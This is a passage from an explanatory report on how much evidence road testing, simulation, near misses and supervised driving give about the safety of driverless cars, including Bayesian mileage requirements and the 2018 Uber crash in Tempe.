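Suppose the car kills someone just after it completes the 69 million miles. The company finds no design fault, attributes the death to bad luck and asks to continue testing. Under the classical method, the car would need to drive 435 million miles in total with no further deaths. Under conservative Bayesian inference, with 90% prior confidence, it would need about 1.56 billion.

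The requirement rises so steeply because the death changes the worst-case prior, which assumes that an acceptable car is the kind least likely to produce the observed record. While the record was clean, that was a car exactly at the target, but after a death it is the safest possible car, because such a car would almost never kill anyone. Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible rate at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, reasoning that tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. With that floor, the death cuts the conservative confidence from 95% to about two in a million.

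A floor of one death in 10¹⁵ miles is probably unrealistic, since it would mean one death in about 300 years of all US driving. If the floor were one death in a trillion miles, the total requirement would fall to about 920 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the floor from historical accident statistics, so better data on fatal hardware failures could save a developer hundreds of millions of test miles.

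The company may be worse off if it does find a fault. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a redesign after a death could make the earlier data obsolete.

### Where could 90% confidence come from?

The best candidate for earlier evidence is verification of a simple backup, such as the safe-stop subsystem that Zhao and colleagues have in mind. The backup may not need machine learning, so engineers could check it against its requirements, much as they would check a lift controller. If the backup is enough to prevent fatal crashes, confidence in it justifies confidence in the car, however opaque the learned software is. Bloomfield and colleagues provide a safety-case template for this kind of design, with separate guards for the environment, the health of the system and its behaviour.

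An assessor can also check what fraction of similar systems that passed the same kind of verification turned out, after long use, to be free of dangerous faults. Driverless cars have almost no such record. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, an assessor would need to see 29 similar systems all meet the target to be 95% confident that at least 90% of such systems do. It would take 27.5 billion clean miles to show by driving alone that even one of them was 100 times safer than human drivers.

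For a learned system, the 90% figure may be little more than optimism, since nobody can check the system against a full specification. A safety case does not usually provide the figure either. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the "calculus of confidence", which would turn the remaining doubts into a number, as "very much a research topic", and expect assessors to rely on qualitative judgement in many situations. An assessor under pressure could remove the need for testing altogether by writing 95% instead of 90%.

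Zhao and colleagues concede much of this, writing that how to support strong enough prior beliefs "requires investigation". They reply that the confidence should rest on the backup rather than the learned software, and that their method at least shows the gap between the evidence and the claim. An assessor who uses a uniform prior also makes an assumption about the car, but that assumption is harder to see and dispute.

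The reply works better for some vehicles than for others. A slow shuttle on a fenced site can nearly always stop safely, but a robotaxi on a fast road can't, and its backup also has to notice the danger. If Zoox's cars had used a backup that relied on the same perception software, it would have missed the same smoke. So the backup needs its own evidence. A safety monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. Salako and Muhammad (2026) find in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that if the records count failures without separating these two kinds, even an assessor who tries to use them conservatively may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

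A weaker claim can limit the risk if the main claim is wrong. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) asks why regulators want evidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 missions when the developer already claims at most once in ten million. The weaker claim helps only if the stronger one might be wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is. Without the weaker claim, the worst case is that a system whose claim is wrong is certain to fail on its first mission, so the risk of an accident on that mission is 10%. If the weaker claim still holds, the risk is about one in 100,000. The benefit shrinks as the system operates safely, because safe operation also rules out the worst possibilities.

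### New software versions and new cities

Some engineers reject carrying evidence forward at all. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Chambers (2025) argues that every change to a line of code or a neural-network parameter invalidates claims based on safe operating hours. Chambers cites a 2019 outage at the internet company Cloudflare, where a single bad firewall rule took down a large part of the web. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* makes the milder point that any software update, equipment change or expansion can make past data less predictive.

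Companies tend to reuse all of the old evidence or none of it, according to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026). Rules in several industries, such as "substantial equivalence" for US medical devices, require a changed system to be no worse than the existing one. But these rules do not specify how much the old record should count towards a claim about the new system.

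Zhao and colleagues calculate this with a model that has two unknown failure rates, one for the old version and one for the new. The same mathematics covers a move from one city to another. The assessor states a prior confidence that the old version meets its target, say 90%, and a separate confidence that the new version is no worse, say 80%. The worst-case prior then has three points:

- a 70% probability that both versions are exactly at the target
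- a 10% probability that both are just unacceptable
- a 20% probability that the old version is nearly perfect and the new one is just unacceptable

Clean miles with the old version count against the second possibility, but they make the third more likely. Only miles with the new version can count against the third. For the human-level fatality claim at 95% confidence, the model gives these requirements:

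| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean miles needed if the old version has driven none | Clean miles needed after 69 million with the old version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million |

Zhao and colleagues round the last figure to 170 million. Even a small drop in confidence, from certainty to 99%, adds 19 million miles to the testing needed.

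The 80% row requires more miles than the 69 million that would be enough if the assessor discarded the old record and tested the new version from scratch with 90% prior confidence. The test from scratch needs fewer miles because it assumes a confidence in the new version that the assessor never stated. Confidence of 90% in the old version and 80% in the update guarantees only 70% confidence that the new version meets the target. Starting from 70%, the new version would need 194 million miles without the old record, and the old record's 69 million clean miles reduce this by 17 million. An assessor who has separate grounds for 90% confidence in the new version should add that belief to the model.

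A second odd result, harder to dismiss than the first, is that more clean miles with the old version can increase the testing that the new one needs. With 80% confidence in the update, the requirement falls to a minimum of about 161 million miles once the old version has driven roughly 358 million, then rises with each further clean mile. It rises because a longer clean record makes it seem more likely that the old version was nearly perfect and that the update made it worse.

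In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) trace this oddity to how the belief is worded. "The new version is probably no worse" allows all the doubt to fall on cases where the old version was excellent. If the assessor can defend the stronger belief that the new version is probably no worse no matter how safe the old one was, the oddity disappears, and confidence in the new version rises steadily with the old version's clean miles, towards the assessor's confidence that the update made things no worse. If that confidence is 99%, a long enough record with the old version could in theory replace new testing.

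The stronger belief is reasonable if the only change is an added independent monitor that can stop the car, because the new version should then fail only where the old one would also have failed. The belief is much harder to defend for a retrained network, which might handle smoke better but cyclists worse. Most updates to a driverless car are probably more like retraining than like adding a monitor.

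Using evidence from one season or place in another needs a separate argument. In a numerical example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that has driven through the winter and will stay in the same city for the summer. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and from this they take 90% confidence that summer is no worse. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones. The step from those percentages to 90% confidence is a judgement, since the car might be bad at something that is more common in summer. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a clean summer gives no reason to think that winter will be no worse.

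Earlier evidence is even harder to use when several things change at once. For Nuro's driverless cars, the hardware, the software and some of the roads have all changed since the supervised phase. If an assessor were 95% confident that each of the three changes did no harm, their confidence that none of them did could be as low as 85%.

### Pricing a city with no record

Insurers face a version of this problem because they must set a price before the first driverless car arrives in a city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, tests a method on 648 Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The failures here are all crashes that Waymo had to report to the federal regulator, regardless of severity or fault.

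Insurers traditionally estimate a city's crash rate by blending the city's own record with the average for all cities, giving the city's record more weight as that record grows. Jang calculates that Austin's record, with 7 million miles, gets a weight of only 12%. Phoenix's record, with 47 million miles, gets 46%, so more than half of the city's estimate still comes from the overall average.

The crash rate estimate for a city with no record of its own has to rely entirely on evidence from other cities. Jang trains a model to estimate how similar cities are from their road networks, population and crash history, then gives the most weight to data from the cities most like the new one. Boston's estimate, for example, relies mainly on data from San Francisco. Its 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles. Miami's runs from 0.045 to 11.3, a 250-fold range.

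The central estimates are less trustworthy than the width of these intervals. Jang's median for Boston is 1.2 crashes per million miles, less than half the rate in any of the four cities with data. The formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. For the version involved in nearly all the crashes, that effect multiplies the rate by about six. Including this effect would raise the Boston figure to about seven, close to San Francisco's.

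These results also depend on the prior. Jang first tried a standard weak prior for how much cities and software versions differ, got intervals that spanned several orders of magnitude, and replaced it with a tighter one. Some of the precision in the published intervals therefore comes from the prior rather than the crash data. More miles in the same four cities would not help much, because the model would still have only four cities from which to estimate how cities differ. In Jang's simulations, the learned measure of similarity needed about twelve cities to reliably beat a simpler one.

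An insurer can at least correct a bad price quickly. In Jang's example, the estimate for Miami falls from 0.68 to 0.30 crashes per million miles if there are no crashes in the first million miles, and rises to 2.1 if there are three. Deaths are too rare to correct an estimate this quickly, because a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would drive about 92 million miles, on average, before its first death.

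## What can simulation, selected scenarios and near misses add?

A fleet with a human-level death rate can drive tens of millions of miles without killing anyone, so developers look for evidence that builds up faster. They simulate driving, test on scenarios chosen for their difficulty, and study near misses, which are far more common than crashes. Developers can easily collect a lot of data in these ways, but it is hard to infer the failure rate on real roads from that data.

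### Finding faults and estimating a failure rate

To find faults, a tester picks situations in which the car seems likely to fail, such as a child running out from behind a van. Software engineers call this directed testing. Estimating how often the car will fail in service requires operational testing, in which situations are sampled at random in proportion to how often they occur in real use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that tests on chosen scenarios mostly resemble directed testing, while ordinary driving resembles operational testing. A car that fails 4% of a set of difficult scenarios will probably fail far less often on the road, but the test alone can't show how much less.

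To estimate that, the tester needs an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of situation arises in real use. The approved operating conditions are not enough. They may include heavy rain without specifying whether it makes up 1% or 10% of driving. Zhao and colleagues define the probability of failure per scenario, or pfs, as the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from the profile. If wᵢ is the share of real driving made up by scenarios of type i, and θᵢ is the chance of failure in a scenario of that type, then

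pfs = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

Suppose a car crashes in one in a million ordinary scenarios, one in 10,000 with heavy rain and one in 100 with thick smoke. If 1% of scenarios involve heavy rain and 0.01% involve smoke, each condition adds about one in a million, and the pfs is about three in a million. If smoke became ten times as common in a bad wildfire season, the pfs would rise to about 12 in a million. The tester can measure the failure rate within each condition, but must estimate how common each condition is from records of real driving, which contain the least data on rare conditions.

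Zhao and colleagues list four questions that scenario-based testing can't yet answer: when to stop, how much risk remains afterwards, whether chosen scenarios improve safety more than ordinary miles do, and how a simulator's accuracy affects the estimate. Many testers stop when they reach a coverage target, such as every combination of road type, weather and speed band. The amount of testing then depends on how wide they make the speed bands. Bands of 1 mph require ten times as many tests as bands of 10 mph, and there is no obviously right choice. Full coverage also doesn't show how much risk remains, because it only means that the car has been through each kind of situation at least once.

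### Do chosen scenarios remove more risk?

Difficult scenarios may well reveal more faults than miles of uneventful driving, but they won't necessarily improve a car faster, because some faults hardly matter. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. A team could fix hundreds of these without making a noticeable difference to users. Ordinary driving, by contrast, tends to reveal the faults that cause failures most often.

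They compare the two approaches with a simple model. The car has one fault, which causes a failure in a fraction q of real scenarios. If a test triggers the fault, engineers remove it completely and add no new ones. After t scenarios drawn at random from real driving, the expected pfs is q(1 − q)ᵗ, because (1 − q)ᵗ is the chance that the fault remains. For chosen scenarios, the tester runs tᵢ tests of type i, each with a chance dᵢ of triggering the fault. The chance that the fault remains is the product of (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ over all types.

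Suppose q, the chance that a fault makes the car fail in a scenario drawn at random from real driving, is one in 10,000, and the tester can run 2,000 tests. Random tests would miss the fault 82% of the time. Now suppose the tester instead runs 100 tests on each of 20 types of scenario, and the fault affects only one type. If that type makes up 1% of real driving, the car fails in 1% of those scenarios, and the 100 tests miss the fault only 37% of the time, which is much better than random testing. If the type makes up 20% of real driving, the car fails in only 0.05% of those scenarios, and the 100 tests miss the fault 95% of the time. Random testing does better in this case because about 400 of its 2,000 tests are of the affected type.

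If tests are divided equally among n types of scenario and the fault affects only one type, the chosen scenarios do better than ordinary driving when that type makes up less than 1/n of real driving. If the fault can appear in any type, they do better only if they are more likely than ordinary driving to trigger it. Zhao and colleagues therefore conclude that neither method is always better. Real testers would run more tests on the scenarios that worried them, which helps if the fault appears in those scenarios.

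### How importance sampling saves simulations

In a simulator, a tester can draw scenarios from the operational profile and count the crashes without putting anyone at risk. But as in road testing, the relative standard error is about one over the square root of the number of crashes, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 crashes. If one run in a million ends in a crash, the tester needs about 100 million runs.

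Importance sampling reduces the number by simulating dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, then giving each crash a smaller weight to compensate. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, write the estimated crash probability, p̂, as an average over n runs:

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ L(xᵢ) I(xᵢ)

Here I(xᵢ) is 1 if scenario xᵢ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight L(xᵢ) is the probability of that scenario in real driving divided by its probability in the altered simulation.

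Suppose a pedestrian steps out between parked cars in one in 10,000 scenarios, and the car hits the pedestrian in 1% of these. The crash probability is then one in a million per scenario. If the tester makes a pedestrian step out in half of all runs, the car crashes in 0.5% of them. These scenarios are 5,000 times as common as before, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash in the estimate. The tester still needs about 100 crashes for a 10% standard error, but gets them in 20,000 runs instead of 100 million.

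### A good-looking estimate that misses half the crashes

Now suppose the same car also crashes whenever it meets thick smoke, which happens in one in a million scenarios, so the true crash probability is two in a million. The tester hasn't thought of smoke and leaves it as rare as in reality. About 99% of the time, none of the 20,000 runs will contain a crash caused by smoke. The tester will then report a crash probability of about one in a million, half the true figure, with a standard error of 10%.

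In the remaining 1% of cases, a single smoke crash appears with a weight of about two, and the estimate jumps to around 100 in a million. The method is unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the common underestimates, but a tester who uses it once will almost certainly get an answer that is too low. The tester can't detect this from the standard error, because it is based only on the crashes that appeared. The tester would need about two million runs to expect even one smoke crash.

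Arief and colleagues proved that this can happen and demonstrated it on a problem with two separate regions of failure. The simplest form of a widely used automatic method found only one region and underestimated the probability of failure by about 50%, even though its reported error was less than 5%. A second method, which works towards failures through increasingly dangerous scenarios, underestimated the probability by 30–40%.

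To solve this, they train a classifier on a first batch of simulations to mark out where failures occur, and deliberately make the marked region too large so that the result is an upper bound on the failure probability. In a test with a car following a human-driven one for 60 seconds, they needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds of computing to assess whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million. They estimated that plain simulation would take 3.7 months. However, the bound is guaranteed only if making a dangerous scenario more extreme never makes it safe. That is plausible for how hard the car in front brakes, but less so for sunlight, which may blind a camera most at one particular angle.

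### The failure rates of OpenPilot and Autoware in simulation

In 2019, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha applied these ideas to OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system for highways, which requires a human to pay attention (*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). They ran its software in a simulator with five other vehicles on about a kilometre of highway, and varied the weather, the starting positions and the other drivers' behaviour. Each run lasted up to ten seconds. They counted a run as a failure if the car crashed or came within 0.1 seconds of a collision.

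Their search method starts with random scenarios, discards the safer ones, creates variations on the rest, and repeats this until it reaches failures. The failure probability is the product of the fractions kept at each step. Four steps that each keep one in ten, for example, would give one in 10,000, which is roughly the rate they found for OpenPilot and equals one failure in 1,250 miles at the simulated speeds. For failures this rare, the method cut the variance of the estimate up to tenfold compared with plain simulation, and a sampler trained on the failures it found cut it about a hundredfold. They checked the estimate against 160,000 plain simulations, which would have contained only about 16 failures, so the check was uncertain by about a quarter.

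The simulations were more convincing as a way to find faults. Many failures happened in direct sunlight or heavy rain. In one, the sun blinded the camera, and the vision software correctly output a high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software handled that uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the car. Engineers testing the two components separately would probably have missed this problem.

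The figure of one in 1,250 miles is much harder to interpret. Most cars with OpenPilot also had radar, which the simulator could not model. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that radar might have prevented some of the crashes. They also left out the system that disengages OpenPilot when the driver looks away. They point out that no search algorithm can correct for unrealistic images or drivers in a simulator.

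In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) put more work into modelling the other drivers. Their open-source simulator starts with a model of normal traffic and adds dangerous behaviour under set conditions. For instance, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a much slower car may fail to brake. They match the probabilities of these events to real crash statistics, then make the events more frequent around the car under test. They report that this speeds up estimating crash rates by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

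One study tested the planning module of Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes that took 936 hours to run. The module crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the study's human benchmark of 1.86 crashes per million miles. That benchmark is close to RAND's rate for reported crashes, while a simulator registers bumps that nobody would report. But even if 60% of human crashes go unreported, the module's rate is about 900 times the human one. The simulator also gave the module the exact positions of everything around it, an advantage a real car doesn't have.

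Autoware's planner may well have been dangerous, but this result alone doesn't establish that. Sun and colleagues don't compare the result with Autoware's record on real roads, or report how often a simulated human driver would have crashed in Autoware's place. Without either comparison, readers can't tell how much of the result comes from Autoware and how much from the simulated traffic.

### Checking a simulator against the road

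Unrealistic traffic can raise or lower the crash rate in simulation. Many simulators replay recorded traffic, in which the other cars follow their original paths whatever the tested car does. If the tested car stops where the original car didn't, the car behind drives into it. *AETHER* (2026) compares replayed and reactive traffic in 656 pairs of episodes with four driving systems. Reactive traffic reduced the collisions that weren't the tested car's fault by about 28 per 100 episodes, but hardly changed the number that were. Under replay, 98% of the not-at-fault collisions with vehicles were rear-end collisions. A developer who counted every collision under replay would therefore mistake crashes caused by the simulator for failures of the driving system.

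Other simulators make traffic too safe. In a pilot test for *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a standard model of how drivers follow each other produced no contacts on its default settings because it kept such large gaps. Simulators also need the right mix of crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that the shares of sixteen crash types in its simulations were close to those in real data. That makes the scenarios more useful for finding faults, but a simulator that matches the mix can still get the crash rate wrong. The simulated sensors need checking too. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) recommends testing whether simulated rain affects a car's perception as real rain does, instead of relying on the simulated rain's stated intensity.

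Zhao and colleagues propose measuring a simulator's fidelity by whether it gives the same estimate of risk as road testing. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. They require 95% confidence that the two estimates are within two percentage points of each other, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises the confidence to 91%. The simulator meets the requirement only after engineers improve it and its near-miss rate rises to 2.9%. They then run 50,000 simulations and get an interval of 2.7% to 3.0% for the near-miss rate.

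This narrow interval applies only to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are compatible with any rate from about 1.8% to 5%, and the extra simulations don't narrow that range. The tolerance would also be useless for crashes, because a simulator in which crashes never happen would agree perfectly with a small road sample that contains none. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that a simulator can match the failure rate on the road while producing quite different failures. They think trust in a simulator will also have to depend on the quality of its physical models and how carefully it was built, but leave the mathematics for that to future work.

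A more direct way to correct a simulator is to run the same test in simulation and in reality. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, did this with a robot arm that picks up objects. They took the average simulated score and added the average difference between real and simulated scores in the paired trials. When the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.72, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. The reduction was just over 20% at a correlation of 0.59, and there was none at about zero. Extra simulations soon stopped helping, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired trials. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, describe a related method that stays valid even if the tester checks the results after every trial, which would invalidate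 an ordinary significance test.

The rule of three also limits the correction for rare failures. Suppose a car completes n paired trials without failing on the road or in the simulator. Real failures that the simulator can't reproduce might still occur at a rate of up to 3/n. No number of further simulations can lower that bound, so any stronger claim needs separate evidence that the simulator isn't missing anything important.

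### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Researchers can use near misses in real driving to learn about crashes before any happen. The usual measure is time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction, so a crash has a time-to-collision of zero. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood, provides a formula for extrapolating from near misses to crashes. Researchers have applied similar extrapolation to rare outputs of language models.

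The analyst first sets a threshold, say 1.5 seconds, and records how far below it each near miss goes. Call this depth y, so that a near miss at 0.9 seconds has a depth of 0.6 and a crash has a depth of 1.5. If the threshold is extreme enough, the depths approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a depth greater than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how deep near misses typically are, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the deepest ones become rare. The analyst estimates both from the near misses, then sets y to 1.5 to get the chance that a near miss becomes a crash. Multiplying that chance by the number of near misses per mile gives the number of crashes per mile.

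The estimated share of near misses that become crashes is extremely sensitive to the shape parameter, ξ. With σ = 0.4, about one near miss in 1,000 becomes a crash if ξ = −0.20, and about one in 65,000 if ξ = −0.25. If ξ = −0.27, the depth can never exceed 1.48 seconds, so crashes are impossible under this model. A modest number of near misses isn't enough to distinguish these values of ξ reliably.

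Still, the predictions are sometimes about right. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, applied the method to a 250,000-kilometre field test and got reasonable agreement with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. By the rule of three, driving that distance without a crash would only give an upper bound of 19 crashes per million miles.

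In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) combined near misses with simulation and compared the results with police records. They simulated five hours of traffic at each of five junctions in Leeds, England, using two models of human drivers. One was a traditional rule-based model, and the other had learned from more than 1,000 hours of real traffic in 19 countries. The rule-based drivers never crashed, and their near misses gave crash predictions that were either zero or invalid.

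The learned drivers did crash, but not at realistic rates. At three junctions they had no crashes. At the other two, their crashes over five hours scaled up to 1,752 and 47,304 a year, compared with police-recorded averages of 0.67 and 2.67. The first figure is partly an artefact, because a single crash in five hours scales up to 1,752 a year. The second corresponds to 27 crashes and is nearly 18,000 times the police average. An error that large would more than explain the gap between Autoware and human drivers in TeraSim, but it is less likely there because TeraSim uses real crash statistics.

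Predictions from the learned drivers' near misses were far better. Liu and colleagues fitted the distribution separately to each simulated hour and averaged the results. At all five junctions, the prediction fell inside the 95% interval for the real crash rate. This is encouraging, since the method used no crash data. But the intervals are wide, because the five junctions together had only 17 crashes in three years. A guess of 1.2 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen inside all five. The predictions were also unstable. When the researchers pooled the five hours before fitting the distribution, the prediction for one junction fell from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, and only three of the five predictions were inside their intervals.

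### Do near misses and crashes have the same causes?

All of this assumes that a crash is a near miss that went slightly further. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) notes that some researchers think a near miss becomes a crash when nobody takes evasive action, while others regard the two as separate kinds of event. Researchers often find near misses by looking for hard braking or swerving. A driver looking at a phone may hit the car in front without doing either, so a record of near misses can leave out the behaviour that causes many crashes.

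Evidence from human drivers is mixed on whether near misses can stand in for crashes. Farah and Azevedo (2017) cite a study of junctions with traffic lights in which the number of near misses explained 70–77% of the variation in crashes, but they warn that the ratio between the two may not be stable. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* found that the contributing factors in crashes and near-crashes were strongly related in the 100-Car study, which recorded everyday driving in the United States. Yet in the same data, near misses in which a driver almost hit the car ahead differed greatly from actual rear-end crashes. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), based on 2,000 near-crashes from a later study, concludes that they are useful for modelling events of moderate and high severity. It leaves the most extreme crashes, which road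 testing is least able to measure, to future research.

Near misses can reveal that a driverless car follows too closely or brakes too late, because those mistakes come in degrees and small ones are common. They are less informative about a car that drives normally until it meets something it can't recognise. Zoox, for example, would have learned very little about how its cars handle smoke from a thousand close calls with cyclists. In supervised cars, some near misses would have been crashes if the safety driver hadn't braked, so developers also simulate what would have happened without the intervention.

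Driverless cars can record near misses in great detail. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes studies that used such recordings from San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles to estimate crash risk on particular roads. But if a car fails to detect a pedestrian, it won't record how close it came to hitting them. To count those near misses, a developer needs another source, such as roadside cameras or software that doesn't share the car's blind spots.

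## What do data gathered under human supervision show?

Before launch, a driverless car covers most of its road miles with a safety driver on board, so its record reflects both the car and the driver. The same is true of software that drafts prescriptions for a doctor to approve, and of AI agents that ask a person before they act.

Let h be the rate of situations that would end in a crash if nobody acted, s the share of these that the supervisor prevents, and f the rate of crashes that supervision itself causes, for example when a safety driver brakes for no reason and the car behind runs into them. The observed crash rate is then

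h(1 − s) + f

If nothing else changes when the supervisor leaves, the unsupervised car will crash at rate h.

Suppose a company has shown that its supervised cars crash no more than once per million miles, and suppose that f is zero. If the safety drivers prevent 90% of crashes, h could be as high as 10 per million miles. If they prevent 99%, it could be as high as 100. We can't tell these cases apart from the crash record alone, because one crash is recorded whether the driver prevents 9 out of 10 or 99 out of 100.

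The rule of three gave an upper bound of three injury crashes per million miles for the imaginary robotaxis that drove a million miles without injuring anyone. If their safety drivers prevented 90% of injury crashes, the bound for the cars alone is 30 per million, about 40 times RAND's figure for human drivers. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars alone match the human rate would take 39 million supervised miles without an injury crash, instead of the 3.9 million needed without safety drivers. If the drivers prevented 99%, it would take 390 million. An assessor who knows only that safety drivers prevent "nearly all" crashes knows very little about the car, because a change from 98% to 99% doubles the upper bound on the car's own crash rate.

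Setting f to zero is the cautious choice. A car driving alone would not have the crashes that a supervisor causes, so a positive f lowers the estimate of h. In principle, supervisors could cause more crashes than they prevent, and the car would then be safer without them.

### How well people supervise a car that rarely fails

The share s depends on the car's mistakes as well as on the driver. Suppose a car would crash 100 times per million miles without its safety driver. In 90 of those cases the danger develops slowly, and the driver prevents 99% of the crashes. In the other ten the danger is sudden, and the driver prevents half. The supervised car therefore crashes 5.9 times per million miles. If engineers fix all the sudden dangers, the supervised rate falls by 85%, to 0.9, but the car on its own crashes only 10% less often. If they fix all the slow ones instead, the car on its own crashes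 90% less often, but the supervised rate falls by only 15%.

Supervisors' attention can also decline. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) traces research on this problem back to studies of radar operators in the 1940s. People who watch for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, and most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes. The decline is more likely when signals are rare and the task demands little, as when watching a car that drives well. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of a partly automated car that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. Some researchers think that holding attention on a dull task uses it up, while others think that the mind wanders.

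In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), volunteers watched for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. They detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on, and they found the task stressful. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a later experiment in which 60 drivers had to spot vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions. Even in the first ten minutes they got at most about 88% right, and their accuracy dropped by between 7% and 21% over 40 minutes. If the share of would-be crashes that supervisors prevented in a real test fell from 88% to 70%, an unchanged car would crash two and a half times as often.

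Seeing a danger is also not enough to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation didn't respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking straight at the object, even though reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed. Apparently they saw the object but expected the car to deal with it.

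In this situation s was about 72% (95% interval roughly 61% to 81%). A company that films its safety drivers' eyes would probably have estimated it at close to 100%.

In their work on conservative Bayesian inference, Zhao and colleagues expect supervisors to get worse as the software gets better. A driver who has watched thousands of uneventful miles follows the traffic less closely and is less ready to believe that the car needs help. A supervised crash rate can therefore rise while the car improves. If h, the crash rate without supervision, falls from 10 to 5 per million miles, but s, the share of those crashes that supervisors prevent, falls from 90% to 70%, the observed rate rises from 1 to 1.5 per million miles.

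These experiments are a poor guide to professional safety drivers. Of the 20 papers on partly automated driving that McWilliams and Ward list, 18 used simulators, and no drive lasted longer than an hour. Companies also choose their safety drivers. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, report that Waymo picks people with good driving records, trains them in defensive driving, restricts their phone use and continually monitors them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues expect these safety drivers to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers do.

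A low estimate of s is optimistic about the car, because a clean record is stronger evidence of the car's safety when the supervisor is inattentive, even though the test itself is more dangerous. If every safety driver had been asleep, the record would reflect only the car's driving. An assessor who uses the 72% from the test track, when the company's drivers actually prevent 99% of crashes, multiplies the observed crash rate by 3.6 instead of 100.

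### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

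The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. Instead, it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown.

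The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and prevent the crash.

Uber had relied so heavily on its supervisors that it made the car itself less safe. It switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

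The earlier crash record contained little warning. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. From September 2016 until the fatal crash, the company logged 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across its fleet, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. None involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. Yet operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for this. The software could not anticipate this danger, but the log showed no harm from it, presumably because the operators or the pedestrians had avoided collisions.

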